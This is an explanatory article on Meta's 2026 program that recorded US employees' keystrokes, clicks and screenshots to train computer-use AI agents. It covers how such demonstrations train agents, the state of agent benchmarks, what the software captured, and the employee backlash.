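# The Meta employee protest against computer tracking for AI training

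## Meta's AI plans and workplace monitoring before April 2026

In May 2026, employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, left flyers around several of its US offices and asked colleagues to sign a petition against software that Meta had begun installing on their work computers in April. The software, part of a program called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), recorded how employees used those computers so that Meta could use the records to train artificial intelligence (AI). According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, many employees thought this came close to helping design their own replacements. Meta was then about a week away from laying off 10 percent of its workforce.

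### AI agents and why Meta wanted them

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal from a person, works out the steps and carries them out with other software, under little supervision. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025, set four working conditions rather than add another definition. First, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, though it could still turn to its user for critical decisions. Second, it had to pursue a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant reliably using outside tools at least three times on its own. Third, it had to be able to change something, such as files on a computer, rather than only converse like a chatbot. Fourth, it had to handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent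 and Anthropic's Claude Code both qualified.

*OSWorld-Human* (2025), a paper on the efficiency of computer-use agents, defines them as AI agents that operate programs and websites much as a human user does, usually by simulating keystrokes and mouse actions. The agent works in a loop. It takes a screenshot, its AI model predicts the next action, such as moving the pointer, clicking or typing, and the computer executes that action. A new screenshot then starts the next round. OpenAI and Anthropic both had versions by early 2025.

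This is an indirect way for one program to operate another. When software has an application programming interface, a set of commands that other programs can call directly, an agent can use those commands instead of looking for buttons. But much software has no such interface. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper presenting one of these agents, explains that the windows and menus built for people are then the only practical means of control. An agent that could use them well could in principle do much of what an office worker does at a desk.

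In April 2026 Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote to employees that the company was building towards a state in which "our agents primarily do the work" and people direct them, review the results and help them improve. Reuters saw the memo, and Profit's *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) carries its account. Meta had already started to reorganise. In March it set up an Applied AI engineering team to produce agents that could do most of the work of building, testing and shipping its products, and it then began moving strong software engineers into the team. It urged staff to use agents for coding and other tasks, even if that slowed them down at first. It was also combining some distinct jobs under a single new title, "AI builder".

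Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had made the business case to investors on an earnings call. He said projects that once needed big teams were starting to be within reach of "a single very talented person", a remark quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta also had a product motive. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, described the goal as agents that help people with everyday tasks on computers, which includes Meta's users as well as its staff. The two aims are compatible, since an agent that learns to fill in forms at Meta also learns something about filling them in elsewhere.

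### Meta Superintelligence Labs and the Scale AI deal

Meta was behind its competitors when it began working on AI agents. By mid-2025, its Llama 4 models had disappointed, critics had accused it of publishing misleading benchmark figures for them, and it had repeatedly delayed the largest version, Behemoth. Meta also had no "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and two Chinese developers did. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued at the end of 2025 ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

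Zuckerberg responded by investing in Scale AI, a San Francisco company that prepares data for training AI. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, along with a small group of his colleagues. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion and expanded its commercial relationship with Meta. The stake carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and Scale remained an independent company with Wang still on its board.

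Scale sold human labor for training AI systems. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) describes how the company, which Wang and Lucy Guo started in 2016, hired workers to draw boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photographs so that self-driving cars could better predict what was in front of them. When chatbots became popular, the workers turned to refining training data for language models and testing the models' performance. Scale's customers included Meta's main rivals.

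At the end of that month Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo that Fortune (2025) published in full. The division combined Meta's long-standing AI research group, its AI product teams, the teams behind Llama and a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of the division, with Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, as his partner. The stated aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone". Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. The memo also listed 11 researchers hired from other AI companies, including Ji Lin, who had worked at OpenAI on Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Meta expected to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on capital projects in 2025, compared with $28 billion in 2023. For 2026 it expected to spend up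 to $135 billion.

The division builds the models that the employees' data was meant to improve. One of its research scientists announced MCI in a staff channel for the Superintelligence Labs team.

Wang had explained why a company might want such data well before Meta hired him. In September 2024, while still running Scale, he discussed the problem with David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in *Unlocking AI's Future* (George and Wang, 2024). AI developers had by then used up most of the easily available text on the public internet. For many of the abilities they wanted next, Wang argued, "the biggest blocker is actually a lack of data", and agents were his first example. The internet holds plenty of finished documents but very little record of how people produced them. George added that nobody had captured a person switching between windows and applications in a form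 that a model could learn from, and Wang agreed. He said models of the time were very bad at using several tools in a row, such as looking something up, writing a short program and then charting the result, which people do without much thought. He proposed recording more of what people do at work and generating artificial data with people involved in the process.

Wang was selling data when he said this, so he had an obvious interest in data being the bottleneck. Part of his argument was soon out of date. He told George that basically no agent worked, and little more than a year later there were 30 prominent ones to catalogue. His point about missing records has held up better. *OpenCUA* (2025) built its own tool to record people at their computers for an agent to learn from, and described the result as the first large-scale dataset of desktop tasks for agents.

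Platformer inferred that MCI was an attempt to fill the gap Wang had described, and Meta's own explanation is consistent with that. The company told reporters that its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, including how they click buttons and use dropdown menus. A company with tens of thousands of office workers can record a very large number of such examples.

### Monitoring at work in the United States

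Employers could record workers' computer use long before they wanted the data to train AI. A group of computer scientists wrote about computerized performance monitoring and the controversy around it in 1986. *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed more recent practice using public comments that 211 workers, unions, trade associations, researchers and others had sent to the White House. The commenters mentioned cameras and microphones most often, followed by computer monitoring software. They said this software can capture keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots, much as MCI does, along with browsing history, messages and attendance. A second GAO report, *Digital Surveillance*, lists much the same capabilities for offices and notes that these tools are popularly called "bossware".

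The commenters gave familiar reasons for workplace monitoring. Employers want to know whether people are working and how fast, a worry that grew with remote work. They also want to judge the quality of the work, and may discipline someone based on what the software recorded. Some monitor to prevent accidents, and others to keep out intruders and stop theft or the misuse of sensitive information. Companies also record customer service calls to train human staff.

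The GAO's commenters chose to write in, so their answers show what happens in American workplaces but not how often. Surveys give a better sense of frequency. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), from the research organization Equitable Growth, reviews three recent ones, and Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Feel Good About Their Job Security but Not Their Pay* adds a fourth, from October 2024.

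| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National survey, 2024 | 1,273 US workers | 69% reported some electronic monitoring; 52% reported monitoring of computers, phones or other devices |
| American Job Quality Survey, 2025 | 18,429 US adults in work | About 42% of employees reported that technology monitored their performance at least a little |
| OECD survey of employers | Managers in six countries | 90% of US managers reported using software to monitor workers |
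| Pew Research Center, 2024 | US workers who were not self-employed | 35% said their employer monitored how they used their work computer; 44% said it monitored their messages |

The figures vary widely, partly because the surveys ask different questions. For example, tracking when someone logs on is enough to count as monitoring in one survey but not in another. The workers' figures could well be too low, because workers may not know they are monitored. In the job quality survey, 17 percent were unsure whether their employer monitored their performance at all. By 2026, computer monitoring software was common for office employees in the United States, though probably not universal.

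In Pew Research Center's survey, 69 percent of workers thought their employer monitored them about the right amount, and only 12 percent thought it watched them too closely. Even among those who reported monitoring, most called it the right amount. This makes it harder to attribute the anger at Meta to a general American dislike of being watched.

Employees who dislike monitoring usually have little leverage. Most US employees work "at will", meaning the employer can dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids it, and they can quit just as freely. Employers can therefore generally require monitoring and dismiss workers who refuse it, within legal limits. A union contract can change these terms. In an Equitable Growth survey from early 2025, about 38 percent of union members said their contract had at least one provision on automated monitoring or management.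 At Meta's US offices, a labor movement was only beginning to form in the spring of 2026.

### Who was watched at Meta, and for what

Pew Research Center found that 48 percent of workers without a bachelor's degree said their employer tracked how quickly they completed tasks, compared with 34 percent of those with one. The gap was wider for tracking of start and finish times.

Meta's workforce had a similar divide. Content moderators, many of them employed by outside contractors, do much of the work of keeping Facebook and Instagram usable by reviewing posts that may break the rules. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, began reporting on them in 2019 and found that automated systems closely tracked their work and that a few errors in a week could get them fired. Data labelers and the people who rate AI models' answers, for Meta and for other companies, worked under similar surveillance and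 with as little job security. Nobody had been counting the clicks of Meta's salaried engineers, whom Newton places at the top of the digital labor hierarchy, in jobs that relied on autonomy and trust. This contrast rests mainly on Newton's reporting, and Meta may still have kept security logs of what its engineers did.

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale University, made a broader version of this point to Reuters when the news of MCI broke. She said companies had used computer logging and screenshots to look for misconduct and time-wasting, and that keystroke logging of this kind meant employers could now watch office staff as closely, moment by moment, as they had until then watched only gig workers and delivery drivers. The latter claim is too strong for American offices in general, since the GAO's commenters had described keystroke and mouse tracking of office workers three years earlier,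 but it is about right for what changed for Meta engineers.

The larger novelty was the purpose of the records, since none of the uses that the GAO listed involves teaching a machine to do the job. An employer that records keystrokes to check productivity wants to know whether a worker is at her desk and how much she gets done, and it has little use for the keystrokes after that. A company training a computer-use agent wants a record of the work itself, because each sequence of what was on the screen and what the person did next can serve as an example for the model to imitate. Meta said it would use the MCI data only to train models and not to assess performance. If it kept to that, the oldest complaint about bossware, that the boss will use it to judge you, would not apply. Employees could still object that their work was helping to build a system meant to do that work without them.

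Companies had recorded people to train AI before. Scale had built a business on paying contractors who knew they were producing training data. Meta had also trained AI on data people had created for other purposes. Wang recalled in the 2024 conversation that it had once used public Instagram photographs and their hashtags to train image-recognition software, and had run into trouble with European regulators over it. With MCI, Meta extended this practice to its own salaried staff, whose ordinary activity on company computers would become training data as they worked.

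## How recordings of people using computers train AI agents

A model that learns by imitation needs demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of screens and actions from someone completing a task. *OpenCUA*, a project by the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and several partners, documents the whole process, from the recording tool to the finished agent.

### From recording to demonstration

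OpenCUA's tool runs in the background on a person's own computer. It captures video of the screen, mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree, which is a structured text description of the buttons, menus and fields on display. A typical task produces thousands of events, because a single pointer movement generates many position readings.

Software then merges these events into actions that an agent could carry out. OpenCUA's rules keep only the start and end points of each pointer movement. They join consecutive key presses into one string of text and treat Ctrl pressed together with C as a shortcut. They also combine several turns of the scroll wheel in the same direction into one scroll.

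Each action also needs a picture of the screen from just before it happened. For a click, OpenCUA's software goes back to when the mouse began to move, then searches backwards for the last visually distinct frame. At the instant of the click, the pointer is already on the right button, so a model trained on that frame could learn to click wherever the pointer is.

The demonstration also needs a goal, since the same clicks could serve several purposes. OpenCUA's demonstrators wrote an instruction for each task, and a language model later made the vague ones more precise. Reviewers rejected tasks with fewer than five steps and graded the rest on how clear, varied and complex they were.

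The project checked for private content at several points. Demonstrators signed a consent form that prohibited recording sensitive information, and they could review everything before uploading it. Team members then reviewed each task, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model rated its privacy risk. The model sometimes gave the highest rating because a password field had appeared on screen, even though nobody had typed in it. Human reviewers were better at spotting these false alarms but slower. The team discarded any task that contained private information.

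Suppose the instruction is "Set the country on the delivery form to Portugal". The finished demonstration might look like the following invented example, which uses OpenCUA's types of action:

| Step | Screen before the action | What the person did | Action in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A delivery form with an empty Country field | Moved the pointer to the field and clicked | click(412, 530) |
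| 1 | An open menu showing the start of an alphabetical list | Typed P, O and R | write("por") |
| 2 | The same menu with "Portugal" highlighted | Pressed Enter | press("enter") |
| 3 | A closed menu, with "Portugal" in the field | Nothing more | terminate("success") |

The numbers in the first action are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the click. The software adds the last row itself so that the agent learns to stop when it has finished.

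### Predicting the next action

During training, the model receives the instruction, the current screenshot and a record of earlier steps, and it assigns probabilities to possible next actions. Training raises the probability of the action that the person took. For one demonstration, the standard imitation-learning loss is:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid I, s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t)$$

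- *L*(θ) is the loss, the number that training tries to make small.
- θ stands for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- *t* is the number of the step and *T* is the last step, which is 3 in the example. The symbol Σ adds up the results for all the steps.
- *I* is the instruction.
- *s*ₜ is the screen before step *t*, and *a*ₜ is the action the person took there.
- *p*θ is the probability that the model gives to that action, based on everything to the right of the vertical bar.
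- log is the natural logarithm.

If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to clicking on the Country field, the first step adds about 0.1 to the loss, compared with about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. Training calculates the loss over many demonstrations and repeatedly changes θ a little to lower it. In practice, a model may not receive every earlier screen in full. OpenCUA's models used three screenshots by default, plus short text descriptions of previous actions.

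The formula doesn't measure whether the task got done. An agent that scrolled down to Portugal instead of typing would serve the user just as well, but the loss would count its choice as an error. For this reason, OpenCUA lists several acceptable actions for each step in the test built from its demonstrations.

### Why small errors matter

If an agent chooses correctly 95 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, its chance of completing a 20-step task is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. Twenty steps is an ordinary length for a task; OpenCUA's demonstrations averaged 18.6. To have an even chance of completing a 300-step task, the agent would have to choose correctly about 99.8 percent of the time.

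Real agents don't fit these assumptions exactly. One wrong click can lead to a screen that appears in none of the demonstrations, where further errors are more likely. An agent can notice a mistake and go back, but flawless demonstrations give it few examples of doing so.

OpenCUA therefore accepted demonstrations that contained mistakes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified the wrong steps, and the researchers excluded them as examples to imitate. Claude also wrote out reasoning for the correct steps, including how to recover from an earlier error. This reasoning raised the agent's success rate to 15.3 percent, from 11.5 percent with a simpler style of written reasoning, on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a working desktop computer in which software checks whether the agent finished each task.

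### Recording ordinary work

OpenCUA's demonstrators knew they were making training data. They chose a task, completed it and described it. Software that records an employee's normal working day produces much messier data.

The biggest gap in recordings of ordinary work is the instruction, because employees don't type "set the country to Portugal" before filling in a form. A company could ask employees to label their tasks afterwards, or have a language model guess the goal from the recording. Some researchers already do something similar by letting an agent explore software, then working out which task its actions would have completed. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, OS-Genesis. If the guess is wrong, the model being trained learns to associate an instruction with actions that don't carry it out.

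Interruptions make splitting a recording into tasks harder. Someone might start an expense claim, answer a message, look something up for a colleague and finish the claim after lunch. Software that cuts the recording in the wrong place could include the lookup as a step in filing expenses.

An office worker's screen also shows other people's data, which may include a colleague's messages, a job applicant's details or a customer's account, and none of those people agreed to the recording. OpenCUA's demonstrators could stop a recording from leaving their computers, but the researchers still thought they needed both human and automated checks. Filtering whole working days would mean checking far more material, most of it showing work done without publication or training in mind.

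One advantage of passive recording is realism. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a newer benchmark of long computer tasks, notes that complete professional workflows rarely become public because they often involve sensitive data or a company's own tools. Its developers had to reconstruct such work from tutorials, online discussions and their own experience. An employer like Meta can record real workflows on its own computers, along with any sensitive data they involve.

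Compulsory recording also avoids the bias that arises when people can opt out. OpenCUA acknowledges that asking for informed consent left out people who understood the risks and declined, and it accepts this limitation as necessary for responsible data collection.

### Do models need real examples?

Meta justified MCI by saying its models "need real examples" of people using computers. There is good evidence that human demonstrations help. It is less clear that a company needs large numbers of them, or that they must come from employees doing their normal work.

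OpenCUA offers the most direct evidence. Its dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks that people performed on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites. Agents consistently improved when trained on more demonstrations. A small model's success rate on the OSWorld benchmark rose from 9.8 to 18.5 percent when its training data grew from 7,000 to 27,000 demonstrations. Most of the additional demonstrations came from Windows and Mac computers, while OSWorld runs on Ubuntu, so some of what the model learned carried over to a different system.

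Raw recordings were much less effective on their own. A model trained on about 27,000 sequences of screens and actions, without written reasoning, completed only 4.4 percent of OSWorld tasks. Results improved after the researchers had Claude write reasoning for each step and added other material, such as general text and exercises in locating items on a screen. Their largest model, OpenCUA-72B, scored 45.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, compared with 5.0 percent for the general-purpose model they started from. But OpenCUA-72B also learned from 8,000 demonstrations produced by other AI models, so human recordings don't account for the whole gain.

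Nayak and colleagues argue that a shortage of good human demonstrations is holding agents back. Their dataset contains about 55 hours of video of experts performing some 10,000 tasks in 87 professional applications. The experts designed tasks they would do in a real job, and the recorder logged every click and keystroke to the millisecond. The researchers prefer continuous video to screenshots because it preserves what happens between actions, but they left a direct comparison of the two for future experiments. The tasks average about 20 seconds each, which is long enough to show how to use a menu but not how to carry out work that takes hours.

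Developers can record fewer people by using synthetic demonstrations. A capable agent can attempt tasks, and its successful attempts can become examples for another model. An agent can also produce demonstrations by following existing web tutorials, as a system called AgentTrek did for more than 10,000 tasks. These methods scale well, but the examples can contain the agent's errors. Nayak and colleagues say that automatically generated datasets are often noisy and that some mark the positions of buttons incorrectly. They were promoting a human-made dataset, but the problem they describe is plausible.

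Reinforcement learning can train an agent without examples of how to complete a task correctly. The agent attempts the task several times on a simulated computer, and software scores the final result of each attempt. Training then makes the actions from the better attempts more likely and those from the worse ones less likely. The agent can thus discover a method that no demonstrator used. However, if every attempt fails, the scores don't show which attempts started well.

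*Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) presents an agent that learned from all three sources. Its developers built about 40,000 tasks that software could check, many of them in imitation websites and desktop programs filled with realistic files. With nearly 100,000 virtual processors, they could run tens of thousands of simulated computers at once. To avoid tasks that were too easy or too hard, they had the agent try each one eight times and kept those it solved at least once but not every time. When the agent kept failing at something, stronger "teacher" models produced new demonstrations.

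The developers still collected recordings from people. They wanted demonstrations of personal tasks that depend on someone's own files and history, and of specialized programs such as computer-aided design tools and the 3D software Blender. They argued that an agent would struggle to discover the knowledge such programs require by trial and error. Their argument supports a narrower version of Meta's claim, but their main experiments don't isolate the effect of the human recordings. In the final round of training, reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on a set of held-out tasks from 0.734 to 0.770, so the agent could already do most of that work after learning from a mixture of human and machine-made demonstrations.

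Other developers can now get much of this equipment without building it. In *CUA-Lite*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released an open platform with more than 30,000 checkable tasks and found that both imitation and reinforcement learning on it improved openly available models. Demonstrations can also be useful after training. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes agents that use a demonstration of the same or a similar task as guidance while they work, but follow the current screen when it differs from the demonstration.

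Meta could have paid people to make demonstrations instead. OpenCUA spent about $20,000 on annotation over six months, and its demonstrators completed roughly ten tasks an hour, which works out to about $9 an hour. Adding written reasoning brought the total to around $32,000. Experts performing long professional tasks would charge much more, but a company with Meta's budget could afford many of them. It could not easily buy recordings of its own employees' everyday work, with its internal tools and unfinished tasks.

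### How good agents have become

By the summer of 2026, agents had largely mastered the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified. The best score in OpenCUA's comparison, from late 2025, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5's 61.4 percent. Qwen-CUA reached 86.2 percent in August 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent that month and the top system, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, at 90.2 percent. The human score, according to gentic.news, is 72.4 percent.

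Most of these tasks take a person about two minutes, but the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a median of 1.6 hours and often require an agent to combine information from several programs. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amounts in receipts and dealing with an email that arrives halfway through. The benchmark measures how many tasks an agent fully completes and gives partial scores for meeting intermediate requirements.

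The table combines results from OSWorld 2.0, *Qwen-CUA* and Steel.dev, which tracks published scores.

| Model | Who ran the test | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | Qwen-CUA's developers | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not listed | 72.6% |
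| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

These scores are only roughly comparable because the benchmark changed between June and August, OpenAI used a subset of the tasks, and Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading. Still, the scores show rapid progress over a few months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was also faster, needing roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation, compared with 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was not yet in Steel.dev's table.

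Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did well, but its score says nothing about whether data from MCI contributed to it.

The failures that OSWorld 2.0 reports are more relevant to Meta's argument than the rankings. Meta had said its models needed to learn about buttons and menus, but the agents of mid-2026 were generally good at operating them. The agents failed because they forgot conditions in the instructions, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors.

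Meta's models may have been weaker at these basics in April, when the program began. Recordings of employees could also have helped train them for longer tasks, provided that Meta could work out what each employee was trying to do and connect the parts of a task that was interrupted. That is a stronger reason for recording skilled staff than the one the company gave, and it would require a more intimate record of their workday.

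### Where other developers got their recordings

Other companies building agents had typically recorded the computer activity of volunteers, who were sometimes paid, according to WIRED's *An Engineer’s Post Protesting Laptop Surveillance Is Going Viral Inside Meta*.

OpenCUA, for example, had 634 demonstrators: 294 people from the crowdsourcing site Prolific, 173 students and 167 workers from four annotation companies. The company workers supplied more than half of the accepted recordings. Thirty-eight of the students belonged to the project's own organization, so there was some precedent for recording an organization's own members. But these students had signed consent forms and chose which recordings to submit.

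WIRED wrote in May 2026 that using workplace monitoring tools to build this kind of dataset appeared to be a new tactic. Neither WIRED nor Platformer named another employer that had tried it, but Platformer's Newton expected other companies to follow Meta.

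## April 2026: what Meta's software recorded and what staff were told

Meta announced MCI on Tuesday, 21 April 2026, in a memo that one of its AI research scientists posted in an internal channel for the Superintelligence Labs team. *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, the open letter that employees circulated the following month, names the channel as "MSL Infra FYI" and describes its audience as limited. The program, however, covered US staff across the company. Reuters obtained the memo and reported on it the same day, so some employees whose computers Meta planned to record may have first heard about it from the press.

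### The stated purpose

According to the memo, Meta was recording staff because its models still struggled to use computers the way people do. The Reuters report in Khaleej Times gives two of the memo's examples, choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* adds moving between several windows and apps to finish a task. The memo told employees they could help the models improve "simply by doing their daily work".

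It is plausible that Meta would want recordings of these actions. A dropdown menu hides its options until someone opens it, so a single picture of a form doesn't show how to fill it in. A keyboard shortcut often has no visible button, and a model can't learn from screenshots alone which keys the person pressed. George and Wang had said that nobody was capturing how people switch between windows.

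A memo that Bosworth had sent the day before, the one about agents doing most of the work, suggested that Meta was interested in more than how people use dropdown menus. He told employees that Meta would collect more internal data under a program it had renamed the Agent Transformation Accelerator. The company would be "rigorous" in gathering data and tests for "all the types of interactions we have as we go about our work". Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), an early version of the Reuters report, also quotes his aim of "a closed loop", in which agents would notice where a person had stepped in and do better the next time. Bosworth didn't say what data this required, but Stone acknowledged that MCI would supply some of it.

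### What the software recorded

MCI was for work computers used by US-based staff. Entrepreneur reported that Meta was giving it to full-time employees and to contingent workers, who work at the company through contract or staffing firms. A pop-up on the laptop asked the user to enable it. Meta said it would not track phones. Meta excluded Europe, where privacy law and worker protections ruled out the software, according to Platformer.

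More details came out over the next few weeks, mainly in a Reuters report of 29 May by Paul and Sterling. They had seen a question-and-answer document that Meta gave employees, along with internal posts by staff who had examined the software. The table separates what Meta said from what employees found.

| Data | Where the information comes from | What was unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements, click locations and keystrokes | Meta's April memo | Whether the software skipped anything, such as passwords |
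| Snapshots of the screen | Meta's April memo | How often it took them and how much of the screen they showed |
| Contents of emails and direct messages sent to US staff | Meta's question-and-answer document | Whether Meta filtered them before training |
| Code changes, web addresses visited, copied text, and when the computer slept or woke | An employee's analysis of MCI's log files | Meta rejected the analysis |
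| Files and attachments | A follow-up memo, which promised that the tool would not read them | Whether a snapshot could still show an open file |

The memo said the software took "occasional" snapshots for context, but Meta gave no interval in its reported statements. The best clue to the frequency comes from employees who complained that MCI was using up their home internet allowance, in some cases a month's quota within days. TechSpot took this as a sign that the software might be logging and uploading data continuously rather than at intervals.

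A rough calculation supports part of that inference. A program that recorded the pointer's position 100 times a second, using 20 bytes per reading, would produce about 58 megabytes in an eight-hour day. A day's typing would take up far less. Input records alone would therefore be very unlikely to exhaust a home internet plan, but images could. An uncompressed picture of a high-resolution (4K) screen takes up about 25 megabytes, so one a minute would add up to 12 gigabytes in a working day. If the software compressed each picture to one megabyte, it would reach the same total by taking one every 2.4 seconds. The complaints therefore suggest that the software sent a lot of image data, without showing how often it took pictures. A fault that made it upload the same files repeatedly would also have used a lot of data.

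Meta was clearer about messages. In its question-and-answer document, it said MCI would record conversations between someone outside the United States and an American colleague if the colleague had the tool enabled. The same applied to any email or direct message that reached a US employee, wherever the sender was. Dave Arnold, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the company had notified staff abroad "in the interest of transparency". He also said the tool focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens.

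Arnold's distinction may accurately describe Meta's intentions, but employees can't learn much from it about what the company collected. A demonstration requires a picture of the screen as well as the click, so a developer with no interest in what an email says may still need to store an image of it.

The most serious claims came from an employee who analysed MCI's log files using Anthropic's Claude. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave MCI access to the additional data in the table. She also found that MCI stored this data without encryption, making it less secure than before. She thought the collection was detailed enough to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". Such a model would cover which option to pick from the dropdown, where to paste the result and what to do next.

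Other employees replicated the analysis, which makes a simple error by Claude less likely, though they could all have misread the logs in the same way. A source also told Business Insider that Meta had monitored activity on company machines in some form for years, which fits part of the analysis. Arnold called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but wouldn't answer questions about its specific claims. Such a general denial doesn't refute a detailed technical finding, but no one outside the company has been able to check the finding in public. Two employees said the post later disappeared, and Arnold didn't say whether Meta had removed it.

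### The list of sites and apps

According to Meta, MCI recorded what employees did on their laptops only on a list of approved sites and apps. Leistner (2026), in *Meta to track staff’s keystrokes and clicks to train its AI, report*, writes that CNBC saw internal messages about the list and counted several hundred entries, including Google, LinkedIn, Wikipedia, Slack and GitHub. Another summary of CNBC's reporting, *Meta Monitors Staff Activity Across Major Sites to Train AI* (2026), adds Meta's own platforms and Atlassian, which makes project management software. The list also included Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor VS Code and Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant.

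Paul and Sterling later put the number at more than 200 apps and websites, based on a list Meta had shared with staff. Arnold confirmed that this was about right. The two counts could describe the same list, or Meta could have shortened it in between.

The list at one point included AI rivals, but Meta removed ChatGPT and Claude. Recording an employee using Claude would have captured a competitor's output as well as the employee's clicks, which would be an understandable reason to exclude it.

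An approved list gives employees some protection: if a bank's website isn't on it, the software shouldn't record an employee checking her balance there. That protection is weaker when the list includes general tools, as this one did. People type many kinds of private questions into Google. A Meta employee worried about losing her job would probably look for another one on LinkedIn. Gmail can contain almost anything, since banks, doctors and schools all send email.

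The April memo, as Reuters described it, didn't specify whether MCI's snapshots captured the whole screen or just the approved window. Many people work with two windows side by side, so a snapshot of the whole screen could include a window that wasn't on the approved list.

### Meta's assurances

Stone publicly defended the program, arguing that Meta's models needed real examples. He described MCI as "an internal tool that will capture these kinds of inputs on certain applications". He said that Meta would use the data only to train models, not for purposes such as performance assessments, and that it had safeguards for "sensitive content". The company gave much the same statement to Fortune, which reported it in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026).

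Zuckerberg repeated the promise about performance in remarks to staff that became public in May. He told them "no human is looking at or watching" what they did on their computers, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He said the material went into an AI model so that it could learn how smart people get things done.

Stone didn't say what counted as sensitive or which types of data Meta would exclude, so employees couldn't tell whether the software would ignore a medical record, capture it and delete it later, or keep it and restrict who could see it. Ignoring the record would protect employees much more than restricting access to it, which would require them to trust everyone with access and the security of the system that stored it.

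Employees reacted so strongly that Meta circulated a second memo on the day of the announcement, acknowledging "a lot of concern". *Meta employees freak out at training their replacements* (Heath, 2026) reports that the memo assured staff that the tool would not read files or attachments, that Meta would mask screen content during training so the model couldn't memorize it, and that the company would keep the raw data under "very tight access control".

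The first of these is narrower than it may sound, because software that doesn't open a file can still take a screenshot while an employee reads it.

In machine learning, masking usually means that part of a training example doesn't count towards the loss. The model still receives the screenshot as input, but training rewards it only for predicting what the person did next, not for reproducing the screenshot. If this is what Meta meant, the model would be much less likely to memorize a message that was on the screen. Meta could also have meant blacking out parts of the image, which would protect privacy more but leave the model with less to learn from.

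Typed text is a harder problem because the model learns to predict it, as with the "por" in the delivery form. If an employee is recorded writing to her manager about an illness, the model could learn to predict the words of that message. In his account of the memo, Heath mentions masking for screen content but not for keystrokes. Meta may have had a filter for keystrokes too, but it hadn't described one.

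Neither kind of masking protects the raw recordings if Meta applies it only during training. Their safety depended on the third assurance, access control, which employees had no way to test.

In the later question-and-answer document, Meta said it would also protect employees by keeping the data "dissociated" from information identifying them. This makes the promise about performance reviews more credible, because a manager can't easily judge someone from records that the company can't look up by name. But it also disadvantages employees, since Meta said it could not find or delete an individual's data for the same reason. Even without a name attached, a snapshot can still identify an employee, since a picture of an inbox often shows whose it is.

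Other AI developers had also sought real office work, but had left more of the screening to the people who supplied it. In January, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload presentations, spreadsheets and other documents from their previous jobs through a data company called Handshake AI. Roytburg notes that the contractors had instructions to remove confidential material first. This relied heavily on the contractors' judgment, and their former employers might well object, but each contractor at least decided what to send.

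### Bosworth's answers to staff

Employees questioned Bosworth on Meta's internal network. The top-rated comment under the announcement began "This makes me super uncomfortable" and asked how to opt out. Bosworth replied that there was "no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop". Colleagues responded with crying, shocked and angry emoji.

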